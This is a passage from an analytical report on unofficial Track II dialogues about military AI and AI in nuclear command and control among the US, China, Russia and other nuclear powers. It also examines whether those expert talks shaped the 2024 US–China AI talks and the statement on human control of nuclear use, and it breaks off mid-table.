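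Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, suggest another explanation, which is that experts in the two countries fear the same things. They collected public statements by prominent technical and policy figures and found that people on both sides worried about AI that escapes human control or improves itself at runaway speed. Because they studied people who had chosen to speak about such risks, their findings can't show how common these worries are. Lu and his Chinese colleagues were openly sceptical about artificial general intelligence at the Brookings webinar six months later.

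I think whether the two sides agree depends more on what each would have to give up than on the subject. In September 2026, American AI companies proposed a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and NPR reported that the idea "did not go over well in China". A slowdown would be a frontier safety measure, but it could also preserve the American lead. Military experts, by contrast, could agree on testing because every navy wants its missiles to work. The two governments' choices fit this explanation. Both supported a 2024 United Nations resolution on AI and sustainable development, which did not restrict their armed forces. In February 2026, both declined to join a summit declaration on military AI that about a third of the participating countries accepted (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)).

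Experts sometimes anonymously suggest strict limits on weapons. In January 2020, a delegation from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held three roundtables in Beijing and Shanghai. Some participants suggested that countries should not use AI for military purposes until international guidelines existed, a broader restraint than anything in the Brookings–Tsinghua papers. Others said arms control would be difficult because both militaries want to hide what they can do. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2020) includes the proposal but does not name the participants who made it.

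Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that will become public. A dialogue that publishes nothing may still be useful to its participants, though outsiders can't check whether it is.

### What happens when one channel closes

Some of this effort is duplicated. Around 2020, two groups of experts separately found that China and the United States mean different things by "autonomous weapon". Both dialogue series use hypothetical accidents, and both have moved on from weapons to biology. Few people know the subject well and can travel, and Chinese scholars have to limit their trips abroad.

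The case for spare channels rests on what happened after China cut off military contacts in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that Washington used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how military talks could resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the talks. Beran has an interest in promoting such dialogues because she is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of them, but her government role also put her in a position to know how they were used.

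Unofficial channels can also keep discussion going when others slow or pause. The INHR–CNAS group must have begun its testing practices around the start of 2023, so military AI stayed under discussion while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were meeting less often. Later, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five times during a gap of more than two years between rounds of the Asia Society's dialogue with the Communist Party.

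One dialogue can replace another only if it covers the same subject. If the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue stopped, the experts on digital trade could not take over an unfinished discussion of how drones should behave in an air intercept. On weapons, the network NPR describes includes only two continuing series with both American and Chinese participants, plus the China–Europe talks if their organisers continue them.

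Having separate series helps most when a problem affects a single host. Minderoo could stop paying for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue without affecting the INHR–CNAS talks, which have had a different funder. But if Beijing stopped its scholars from meeting Americans, or Washington refused them visas, every US–China series would suffer. Kennedy told NPR that Track II dialogues need some support from both governments to work.

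The INHR–CNAS series would be slightly less constrained in such a case, because its Indian and European members could keep talking to each side. The China–Europe dialogue does not need American participants. Its European members could pass on American worries about an AI accident, but Chinese generals would still have to ask Americans what the Pentagon would do next.

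## Which unofficial talks on AI and nuclear stability include Russia or other rivals?

Russian experts have discussed AI and nuclear weapons with Americans and Chinese, but no public series that includes them has lasted as long as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Most of the record comes from three projects, all of which have ended. SIPRI ran workshops in Europe, Asia and New York and published its final report in 2020. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of past and present European leaders, compared the views of the five recognised nuclear powers in 2023. Experts from the same five countries, known as the P5 because they are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, met in the Normandy P5 Initiative from 2022 to 2024.

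Russians also belong to the multinational group in the INHR–CNAS dialogue. That group publishes joint texts, which don't reveal what the Russians argued.

### SIPRI's workshops

SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, examines whether nuclear-armed states might start an arms race in AI and how AI could affect strategic stability. It draws on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a final one in New York. More than 25 experts from eleven countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan, attended the New York meeting, according to EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*.

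The Beijing workshop took place on 6–7 September 2018, a year before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams first met. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Liu Chong of the Tsinghua team works, co-hosted it. Participants from seven countries gave papers and then worked through scenarios in smaller groups. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) collects essays by 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States.

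One finding is that American analysts worry about a warning system reporting an attack that isn't happening (a false positive), while Chinese analysts worry more about their system missing a fast, stealthy strike (a false negative). Saalman finds similar misgivings in Russia.

This affects how each country would set up the same software. Suppose a warning program checks 1,000 harmless objects a year and scores how closely each resembles an attack. With a high threshold, it might raise one false alarm a year but miss 20% of real missiles. With a low threshold, it might raise ten false alarms a year but miss only 2%. American officers would lean towards the high threshold and Chinese officers towards the low one, and each could call their own choice safe. To set common standards for testing warning software, the two countries would have to agree on which mistake is worse.

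The Russian and American participants agreed that commanders under time pressure may trust a machine too much, but that a machine that processes data faster could also leave people more time to check it. The group agreed less on which forum should discuss the subject. Russian, Chinese and American experts suggested the UN Disarmament Commission or a new group of governmental experts. Chinese participants also proposed the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include Russia but not the United States. The Americans doubted that those bodies could set aside their political agendas.

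### Two Russian views from before the war

Vasily Kashin, a specialist on China's defence industry at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, explained in Saalman's volume why Russia wanted military AI. Russia's economy in 2018 was less than a fifth the size of America's or China's, adjusted for price differences. Kashin thought Russia could compete only by concentrating money on a few potential breakthrough technologies, and AI ranked high among them.

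Kashin's examples show how close AI already was to the nuclear forces. The Strategic Rocket Force had put into service Nerekhta, a small robot vehicle that guards nuclear assets against saboteurs. A state research agency was reportedly paying for software to analyse satellite images. Russia was also testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The technology did not always work, and operators of the Uran-9, an unmanned light tank, had trouble seeing what was happening around it in combat. He proposed no limits on these programmes.

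Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on arms control, was more worried, mainly about "strategic time pressure". AI speeds up data analysis, so armed forces gradually hand over to it the collection of data, then the processing, and then parts of the response. He compared the outcome to stock exchanges, where people set priorities and trading programs make thousands of deals a day. A future commander might choose one of several scenarios that AI had prepared and press a start button, and software would then carry it out.

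Kozyulin judged AI by its effect on the two kinds of stability that Soviet and American negotiators discussed around 1990, crisis stability and arms-race stability. He argued that AI threatens both if it makes a first strike more effective and retaliation easier to avoid. Most of his examples were American, including missile defence and armed drones.

On autonomous weapons, he thought a preventive ban was a distant possibility. A political declaration would be the easiest step and could lead to verification and then to legally binding obligations. As a model for national rules, he suggested Britain's doctrine on unmanned aircraft and even the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. He also wanted to update two European agreements:

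- **The Vienna Document**, under which states exchange data on their major weapons, could cover armed autonomous drones. States could then visit one another's airbases, see new types demonstrated and receive notice of exercises.
- **The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe**, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, could add new categories such as armed drones and autonomous ground vehicles.

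Kozyulin admitted that political conditions in 2019 were unfavourable. They became much worse, and Russia formally withdrew from the conventional forces treaty in November 2023.

### What the invasion of Ukraine changed

Several unofficial channels between Russia and the West were open in the year before the invasion of Ukraine, but AI does not seem to have been a main subject in any of them. The Dartmouth Conference met on Zoom in June 2021 (The Christian Science Monitor, *How US Russian citizens diplomacy caught fire*, 2021). The same month, retired American and Russian officers held the third online meeting of a military dialogue that the Stimson Center had taken over from the EastWest Institute (Stimson Center (2021)). In January 2022, ELN, NTI, the Munich Security Conference and the Russian International Affairs Council were still working together in a group with members from the United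 States, Canada, Russia and 15 European countries. The group published six principles for strategic stability (EASLG (2022)).

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Direct flights between Russia and the European Union stopped within days, and sanctions on Russian banks made it harder to pay Russian guests' expenses. In April, Russia's justice ministry closed the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Russian prosecutors can also declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", and Russians who take part in its work then risk prosecution.

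Masha Vorontsova, a Russian marine biologist, said at an event reported by Russia Matters that about 5,000 scientists who had signed a letter against the war were on an unofficial blacklist. She argued that contacts between scientists matter most when diplomats have stopped talking.

These pressures probably changed who could speak for the Russian side. Oleg Shakirov, who had worked at the PIR Center and other Moscow institutions, was at Tufts University in the US by autumn 2022 and later became a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins (European Leadership Network). He wrote ELN's study of the Russian debate for a project funded by the US State Department, which an expert still living in Moscow would have had reason to hesitate to join. This is a harsh form of the Autonomy Dilemma, since someone who has moved abroad can write more freely but is less likely to be heard in the Russian defence ministry.

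Chinese, French, British and American experts attended the Normandy initiative's first roundtable, held in Caen on 22 September 2022, but Russian experts did not. The war in Ukraine had "made it impossible to invite experts from Russia", according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022). The convenors had planned the meeting for 2021 and then for early 2022, but the pandemic and the war delayed it. Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022) records that they did consult Andrey Belousov, Russia's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, that summer.

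After a short gap, Russian experts attended the next roundtable in person, in Geneva on 16–17 March 2023 (Strategic Foresight Group, *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2023).

### ELN's comparison of the five powers

ELN commissioned surveys of the Chinese, French, Russian and British debates and discussed them at a workshop. At a second workshop, experts from all five powers, including scholars, defence practitioners and people from companies, played two tabletop exercises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools.

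Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five states see value in AI for detecting threats early, understanding situations and supporting decisions. All five also endorse keeping humans in the loop, though it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by it. Saltini recommended a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into NC3, and a scoring system to identify them. For less risky systems, Saltini proposed that governments discuss human control while Track II groups work on technical questions, such as how to make sure people are actually overseeing a machine.

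*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Shakirov, European Leadership Network, 2023) describes two groups of Russian experts that only occasionally overlap. One group writes in military journals and concentrates on the technology, while the other writes in international relations journals and looks at the same problems from a diplomatic and political angle. Russians at Track II meetings on strategic stability are likely to come from the second group and may know little about what the rocket forces are buying.

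Shakirov suggested that states list their fears about AI and nuclear weapons, analyze each one and work out how to prevent it. Shakirov also suggested that they look for uses of AI that make relations more stable, and check whether AI in auxiliary systems could affect critical ones. For example, if maintenance software wrongly reported that half of a country's missiles were broken, the country's leaders could think they had to fire the rest early.

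Shakirov's most concrete idea builds on Soviet–American arms control, in which each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. He asked whether a similar promise could bar cyberattacks on some AI systems in the nuclear forces. Kahl's later pledge would instead forbid using AI to interfere with NC3. A hacker who corrupted an AI warning system with ordinary tools would break Shakirov's rule but not Kahl's, so a treaty would need both rules.

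### The Normandy talks

The Normandy initiative was the longest of the three efforts to bring Russians into the discussion after the invasion began to disrupt contacts. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) convened the talks. They had support from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The talks began with nuclear risk in general and narrowed to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

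In December 2023 the P5 experts held their first focused session on the subject. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), they discussed a joint declaration, which the UN Security Council could endorse, that a human will always remain in the loop. They also suggested that each power explain how AI would change its nuclear doctrine, and that the official P5 Process, in which the five governments have met since 2009, take up AI.

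An online meeting on 24 June 2024 considered why the five governments were avoiding the topic. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists reasons including secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was not mature enough and a denial of any risks. The five had not agreed even on a general declaration about human responsibility for nuclear use. The experts thought they should be able to, since the governments had already made such statements individually or, in the case of the United States, Britain and France, together. That was optimistic, because China did not join the presidents' statement until five months later.

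The concluding roundtable, in Geneva in December 2024, brought together political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and scholars from all five countries. The two convenors published different accounts of what it recommended about neural networks, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data:

| Question | GCSP's account | Strategic Foresight Group's account |
|---|---|---|
| May a neural network help detect an attack? | No, and it should not be in any military system | Yes, if another source checks it |
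| Should the five be transparent about AI in NC3? | Yes, transparency is critical | Ideal, but impractical in the short term |

GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) and Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describe the talks. GCSP acknowledges that participants expressed conflicting views and that its summary is not a consensus document. A broad ban had no chance with governments, since the Pentagon's Project Maven already used neural networks to find targets in video. Requiring a second source of information is more practical, and warning officers would recognise the idea, but it helps only if the source is independent, since two programs that learned from the same satellite images might make the same mistake.

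The Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute developed the discussions into a longer proposal, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). It would physically separate the launch command from warning and decision-support systems, so that a faulty program could not send a launch order, though it could still mislead a president. The five powers would also promise not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command, control and communications systems, poison the data those systems use, or build AI that could start a pre-emptive strike based on its prediction of an attack.

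According to the framework, AI can give leaders more time to decide, contrary to the usual warning that it leaves them less. Software that analyses a radar signal in one minute instead of eight gives a president seven more minutes to think. But if both sides use the extra speed to act faster, neither gains any time, and each has to leave more decisions to software.

The paper is less convincing about which countries should fear AI that finds hidden missiles. It argues that this concerns mainly China, which relies on road-mobile launchers, whereas Russia and the three Western powers rely much more on submarines. But Russia has road-mobile missiles too, and one of Kashin's sources describes Nerekhta robots guarding them in an exercise near Irkutsk.

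The experts' main request was for the official P5 Process to take up AI, but in February 2025, fourteen months after they first asked, it still had not done so. The Strategic Foresight Group has since moved to a wider topic and published a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks, which GCSP launched in July 2026 (GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026)).

### How far Moscow goes

Russian officials accept general principles about military AI but refuse binding rules. Russia belongs to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the group's consensus principles include human responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. But Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure at UN talks in Geneva in 2026, where proposals ranged from a treaty banning AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge (Arms Control Association, 2026).

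Kozyulin also wanted to start with a political declaration, so he and his government could have supported the same first step. They differ on what should follow, because he saw the declaration as a step toward verification and legal obligations. Kashin's account suggests the government might resist them because a country that hopes AI will make up for a smaller budget loses more by restricting it than a richer rival does.

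Russian practice in nuclear command is harder to establish. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that Russia uses AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield, and sees AI in command systems mainly as support for human decisions. The American analyst Samuel Bendett told Fox News that Perimeter, the Soviet system often called Dead Hand, still works. He takes this as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic to fully automatic control.

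### What continued in 2025 and 2026

The Normandy talks seem to have had no successor with the same membership and subject. Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons continue, and so do unofficial meetings with Russians, but public accounts rarely describe a meeting that combines the two.

| Talks | Russians present? | AI on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI escalation workshop, September 2025 | Not stated | Yes |
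| Pugwash workshop in Rome, July 2026 | Not stated | Yes |
| The Trialogue, moved to Stimson in 2025 | Yes | None reported |
| Track Two conference, October 2025 | Yes | Not the theme |
| NTI's fail-safe dialogue | No, China and the US only | Not clear |

SIPRI invited diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, to Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025. They worked through three scenarios to examine whether military AI creates or worsens risks of nuclear escalation. SIPRI did not name the seven states, but at least two must have come from outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which makes this one of the broader meetings on the subject.

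Pugwash held a plenary on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons in Hiroshima in November 2025. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, Meyer (2025) noted that nuclear weapons were once a disruptive technology and that states have abandoned some of the agreements that restrained them. In July 2026, 20 specialists met for a day in Rome to discuss AI in early warning and command, and whether AI could help verify arms control (Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026)). That week, Nobel laureates and others adopted a declaration on the subject. According to European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), it sets out broad principles, while their 2025 declaration in Chicago had more specific proposals for human control.

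Large gatherings of this kind do not replace a small group that meets repeatedly. Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, called the turn from cooperation to competition the most worrying trend. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), which quoted her, also reported that informal contacts like those between American and Soviet scientists are less common than they used to be.

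The Trialogue comes closest in membership to the missing talks among rivals on AI and nuclear stability. It holds Track II meetings of American, Russian and Chinese experts in other countries, and the Middlebury Institute started it before handing it to Stimson (Stimson Center's *The Trialogue*). At one discussion, a Russian speaker defended President Putin's offer to keep the limits of New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, for a year after it expired (The Trialogue). Such an agenda could easily include AI. The citizen-diplomacy group Track Two brought together 38 Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Chinese and Europeans for five days in October 2025, so at least some Russians could still attend such meetings.

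NTI has considered a workshop for all five powers, but described it only as a possibility for 2026 or 2027 (NTI, 2026). It runs fail-safe talks between American and Chinese experts on preventing the mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and was planning a third US–China meeting in Beijing for about October 2026.

Official contacts have recovered faster than unofficial ones. New START expired in February 2026, and the United States and Russia resumed their military dialogue at about the same time (CBS News). Chatham House argues that unofficial talks are still needed because layoffs at the State Department removed many people who knew how to negotiate arms control. Experts outside government now hold much of that knowledge and could pass it on through a Track II dialogue.

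### India and Pakistan

Indian and Pakistani experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons in the same SIPRI project, and both countries were represented in Beijing and New York. The Sri Lanka workshop focused on South Asia, and SIPRI planned a separate volume on the region. It is unclear whether any Track II dialogue solely between India and Pakistan has taken up AI.

The time pressure Kozyulin describes would be worse between India and Pakistan than between Russia and the United States, because a missile could cross the border and reach a major city within minutes. Their four-day conflict in May 2025 showed how quickly fighting can start. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites that conflict as one reason for a workshop on nuclear crisis communications in Geneva in February 2026. Sethi's policy brief *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts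 Deterrence Stability* identifies four ways military AI could destabilise deterrence even if states keep humans in the loop.

NTI's planners suggest that the recognised nuclear powers hold Track II talks on fail-safe measures with the other nuclear-armed states, with the power closest to each state leading its talks. China would presumably approach Pakistan. This could spread good practice without Indians and Pakistanis having to meet, but neither side would learn directly what the other fears.

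### What is a US–China understanding worth without Russia?

How much Russia's absence matters depends on what the United States and China promise each other.

A promise by the United States and China that a human will decide on any nuclear launch can work without Russia. If Moscow handed that decision to software, Washington would gain little by doing the same, since American submarines could retaliate anyway. Chinese leaders would still be safer knowing that a person had to order any American launch.

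Limits on warning software need to include Russia. The United States uses the same satellites and radars to watch for Russian and Chinese missiles. If it agreed with China to keep neural networks out of these systems, it would accept the same limit against Russia and get nothing from Russia in return. China also watches more than one rival. A two-country deal is therefore weakest on the steps before the final decision, where a limit would be most useful.

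Promises about what one country does to the other fall in between. Washington could agree not to use AI against China's nuclear command system and leave its plans for Russia unchanged. But a Russian hacker who broke into the Chinese system and left false evidence pointing to the United States could make it look as if Washington had broken the agreement.

The Normandy convenors wanted all five powers to draft the rules together. They proposed either working-level talks leading to a declaration, or a short statement in which the five leaders direct officials to work out the details. Singer warned in 2024 against adding AI to existing official talks too early, because states might refuse to discuss command systems without security guarantees. Russia already has such demands, and Russian experts in Beijing complained about American missile defence and Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme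 for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons.

The Normandy experts were divided on this at their June 2024 meeting. Many said that AI in NC3 could not be discussed apart from cyber and space security, but the group also thought governments might achieve a declaration on human responsibility if they kept it separate. Both views can be right, because the declaration would require little of each power, while limits on warning systems would affect the whole nuclear balance.

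On 23 February 2026, an American delegation met Russian officials in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral nuclear treaty and was due to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to European Pravda's *Reuters* (2026). If negotiators add AI to that treaty, Moscow can ask for concessions on missile defence in exchange. If they leave it out, Russia may have no official forum in which to discuss AI in nuclear command with both the United States and China.

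## Did unofficial dialogue lead to the 2024 talks and the nuclear statement?

In May 2024 the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had hoped for both. At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launches was one of the points the teams had agreed on, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the teams' glossary, although it has no entry on the subject. Tech Policy Press published a similar claim that the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the official talks.

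Kahl did not say that the experts had persuaded anyone, and his account would still be true if officials had the idea first and the experts adopted it.

### The order of events

| Date | Event | Track |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen publish essays on the first three rounds | II |
| 2022 | The US, Britain and France promise human control over nuclear use; the US repeats this in its Nuclear Posture Review | I |
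| June 2023 | Sullivan announces that Washington wants a global accord on the subject | I |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside, near San Francisco, to open talks on AI | I |
| December 2023 | Experts from the five recognised nuclear powers discuss AI in nuclear command | II |
| 5 April 2024 | Hass and Kahl publish their essay reporting the teams' nuclear consensus | II |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | I |
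| 30 August 2024 | The two teams publish their glossaries | II |
| 10 September 2024 | China does not sign the Seoul summit's text on military AI | I |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima | I |

AI was the third of three results Biden announced at Woodside, after renewed military contacts and cooperation against fentanyl. He said the two countries would "get our experts together" to discuss the risks, but did not specify them (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang had cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents were about to ban AI from armed drones and from the control of nuclear warheads, but the announced results included neither ban.

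Hass and Kahl published their essay with Brookings nearly five months later. They described an understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, in addition to the principles on international law and human oversight that Allen had reported in 2020. They explained that the two sides had worked discreetly, partly to help their governments "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other". They did not say when the teams had reached the nuclear understanding. They wrote that the official talks would begin within weeks, so the governments had planned the meeting before the public knew what the experts had agreed.

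In Lima the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) readout. Reuters reported in Dawn that China's official summary made the same point. The promise is political and is not part of a treaty.

### Telling influence from coincidence

There are four ways to test whether the experts influenced these results, and the easiest is to compare dates. If the government took up an idea before the experts did, it didn't get the idea from them. The experts having an idea first doesn't prove influence, though, because by 2023 many people were calling for the same things.

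Shared wording can be stronger evidence of influence, depending on how unusual it is. If two presidents repeated an odd phrase that only one group of experts had used, it would be hard to explain as chance, but a phrase that any diplomat might have chosen is weak evidence.

The experts also needed access to someone who could use their idea. Many of them had it, but access does not show that officials took their advice. Testimony from an official who received the idea would be much better evidence, especially if the official had no reason to flatter the experts.

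Without the experts, two governments that already wanted to meet might still have done so, perhaps a few months later or with a worse agenda.

### Did the experts bring about the official talks?

The timing is consistent with the dialogue having contributed, since the teams held their eighth round, in Milan, less than seven weeks before the Woodside summit. But by then they had been meeting for almost four years without any official talks, and they had met less often in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier years.

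By 2023, political leaders had also started to care about AI. Biden said at Woodside that almost every major leader he met wanted to talk about it. In October 2023, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative and Biden signed a sweeping executive order on AI. Two weeks before Woodside, China and the United States were among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit, which Sandia National Laboratories describes as an early sign of China's willingness to engage. These events would have pushed the two governments towards a conversation even without the unofficial dialogues.

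Each government also had its own reason to want a channel. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in engaging China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Beijing seems to have had a different aim. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* cited the journalist Bill Bishop, who wrote that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls". Semafor also noted that the Biden administration had recently set up similar groups with China on economic and financial issues, so one on AI was not a surprising next step.

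Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Walter Isaacson in an interview published as PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that he held a series of meetings with his Chinese counterpart and that "together we teed up" the talks for the two presidents. He did not mention unofficial dialogue. In an essay a month earlier, he had called Track II talks valuable and said they should continue alongside official diplomacy, but he did not suggest that they had started it. His silence is only weak evidence against the experts who credit unofficial dialogue, because nobody asked him where the idea came from and former officials tend to remember their own meetings best.

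Sarah Beran told NPR that Biden's White House used Track II dialogues to prepare for the return of military talks, which gives the experts a little more support. Her account does not show that the White House used such dialogues on AI, or that the Brookings–Tsinghua series was one of the channels.

The experts had the access they needed, through official observers and the summaries that the think tanks sent to government departments. A Chinese official who read those summaries would have learned that Americans could discuss AI weapons for a day without lecturing on Taiwan or human rights. That might have made an official meeting look less risky. Hass and Kahl said they wanted this effect, and it is plausible, but the argument rests on their description of their own aims. The Tech Policy Press account adds little evidence, since its phrase "lay the groundwork" closely matches the title of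 Hass and Kahl's essay and may repeat their view.

### Why Geneva produced little

The Geneva meeting lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). It produced no joint statement or agreement. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) notes that the officials were mid-level and that both governments had set low expectations beforehand.

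The list of participants that the White House (2024) published, together with later accounts, shows how differently the two governments had prepared.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department | The head of the foreign ministry's department for North America |
| Also present | The Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office |
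| Main aim | A technical discussion of extreme risks | Relief from export controls |
| Complaint afterwards | China's "misuse of AI" | American "restrictions and pressure" |

The aims come from Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, and the complaints from an Associated Press report published by PBS, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Singer describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts, though China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries. But a diplomat responsible for relations with America led the Chinese group. The newsletter Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US–China relations, much like the two countries' climate talks, and AI safety as secondary.

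The two governments also disagreed about who should make the rules. China said in its summary that it wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance, while the Americans called for global consensus without mentioning the UN (Sandia National Laboratories).

On the Brookings podcast, Hass blamed poor diplomatic preparation for the "shambolic" meeting and said the two sides should align their agendas before the next one. Lack of time may not have been the problem, since China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports months of preparation. The Chinese agenda should not have surprised anyone either, because Bishop had predicted it six months earlier. The day before the meeting, American officials stressed that their policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

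The two governments seem to have understood each other fairly well but wanted different things. China wanted to discuss the chip restrictions, and the United States refused to bargain over them. More planning could have moved the dispute to separate talks or persuaded one side not to attend, but it could not have resolved it. To deal with the dispute, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the AI talks and having each country pair senior officials with technical experts.

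The Americans raised nuclear weapons in Geneva. Six weeks later, Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council official who co-led their delegation, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "autonomous systems" should not get near a decision to launch a nuclear weapon and that all countries should sign up to that. The Washington Times (2024) reported him as saying that China did not agree and had rejected the limit in Geneva. The newspaper paraphrased this remark, so it is unclear whether the Chinese officials objected to the principle, to the wording or to discussing nuclear weapons at the talks. The Japan Times had reported that both delegations stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Both reports could be true, since a government can fear such a war and still decline to make a promise about it to a rival.

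The meeting was disappointing even by Chhabra's modest aim of giving the two countries a channel that was open "if and when that becomes useful and needed". As Xiao noted in September 2026, the governments held no further AI dialogue for more than two years, and they agreed to start again only in May 2026. Sullivan, who helped to arrange the meeting, is more positive about it. He concedes that it had no significant results but says the officials identified areas of risk that needed more work.

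### What the experts had prepared

If five years of expert dialogue had prepared the governments well, Geneva is where one would expect to see it. The agenda that Hass and Kahl proposed in April shows how far apart the two levels were. They wanted the officials to discuss:

- how to avoid unintended escalation by keeping humans in charge of AI-enabled systems
- AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids
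- AI that helps people make and release pathogens
- deepfakes, including how to label them and which channels to use when one starts to spread

The list does not include export controls. The experts had good reason to leave them out, since no group of scholars could settle the issue and it might have taken up every meeting. But a Chinese foreign ministry official who read the essay would not have found the subject the Chinese delegation cared about most.

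The military items had a further problem because neither country's defence ministry appears on the White House list. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent most of their time on weapons and had compared their first six definitions that February, but the people who buy and operate weapons apparently did not attend the Geneva talks. The Washington Times described American aims that sound much like the experts' work, including a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information about testing. Without the Pentagon or the Chinese military, the officials in Geneva could have discussed testing but could hardly have exchanged any results.

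Fu Ying, who helped found the dialogue, is a former vice foreign minister, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Tsinghua team could probably reach that ministry more easily than any other Chinese agency, but the ministry still came to Geneva with its own priorities.

This evidence weakens the claim that the experts laid the groundwork for Geneva, though it does not show that they did their work badly. They had prepared to discuss military AI, but the governments discussed AI in general and ended up arguing about trade. The experts may have made it easier for officials to agree to meet, but there is little sign that they shaped what the officials said.

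### Where the nuclear sentence came from

The American commitment to human control over nuclear weapons fairly clearly did not come from unofficial dialogue, because Washington made it long before Hass and Kahl reported that the teams agreed on it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the commitment jointly in a document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon repeated it that October in the Nuclear Posture Review, its periodic statement of nuclear policy. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that China's military had not matched the American pledge.

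Kahl was still the Pentagon's top policy official when it published the review, and he led the American delegation after leaving the Pentagon. The principle therefore most likely passed from the government to the experts, at least on the American side. If so, the Brookings team resembled the American scientists who took their existing arguments about missile defence to Pugwash.

The teams may still have reached their understanding before 2022 and kept it private. Schneider recalled at the webinar that the team's first set of scenarios already included AI and nuclear use, and that the players had wondered whether they were ready to talk about it. But the possible limits Allen listed in December 2020 did not include one on nuclear launch, and no public document shows when the teams agreed.

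Three allies made the nuclear promise first, and China joined the United States in making it later. Meserole had instead expected norms to start between the two superpowers and then spread.

The wording of the different promises is more interesting than their dates.

| Source | What humans should control |
|---|---|
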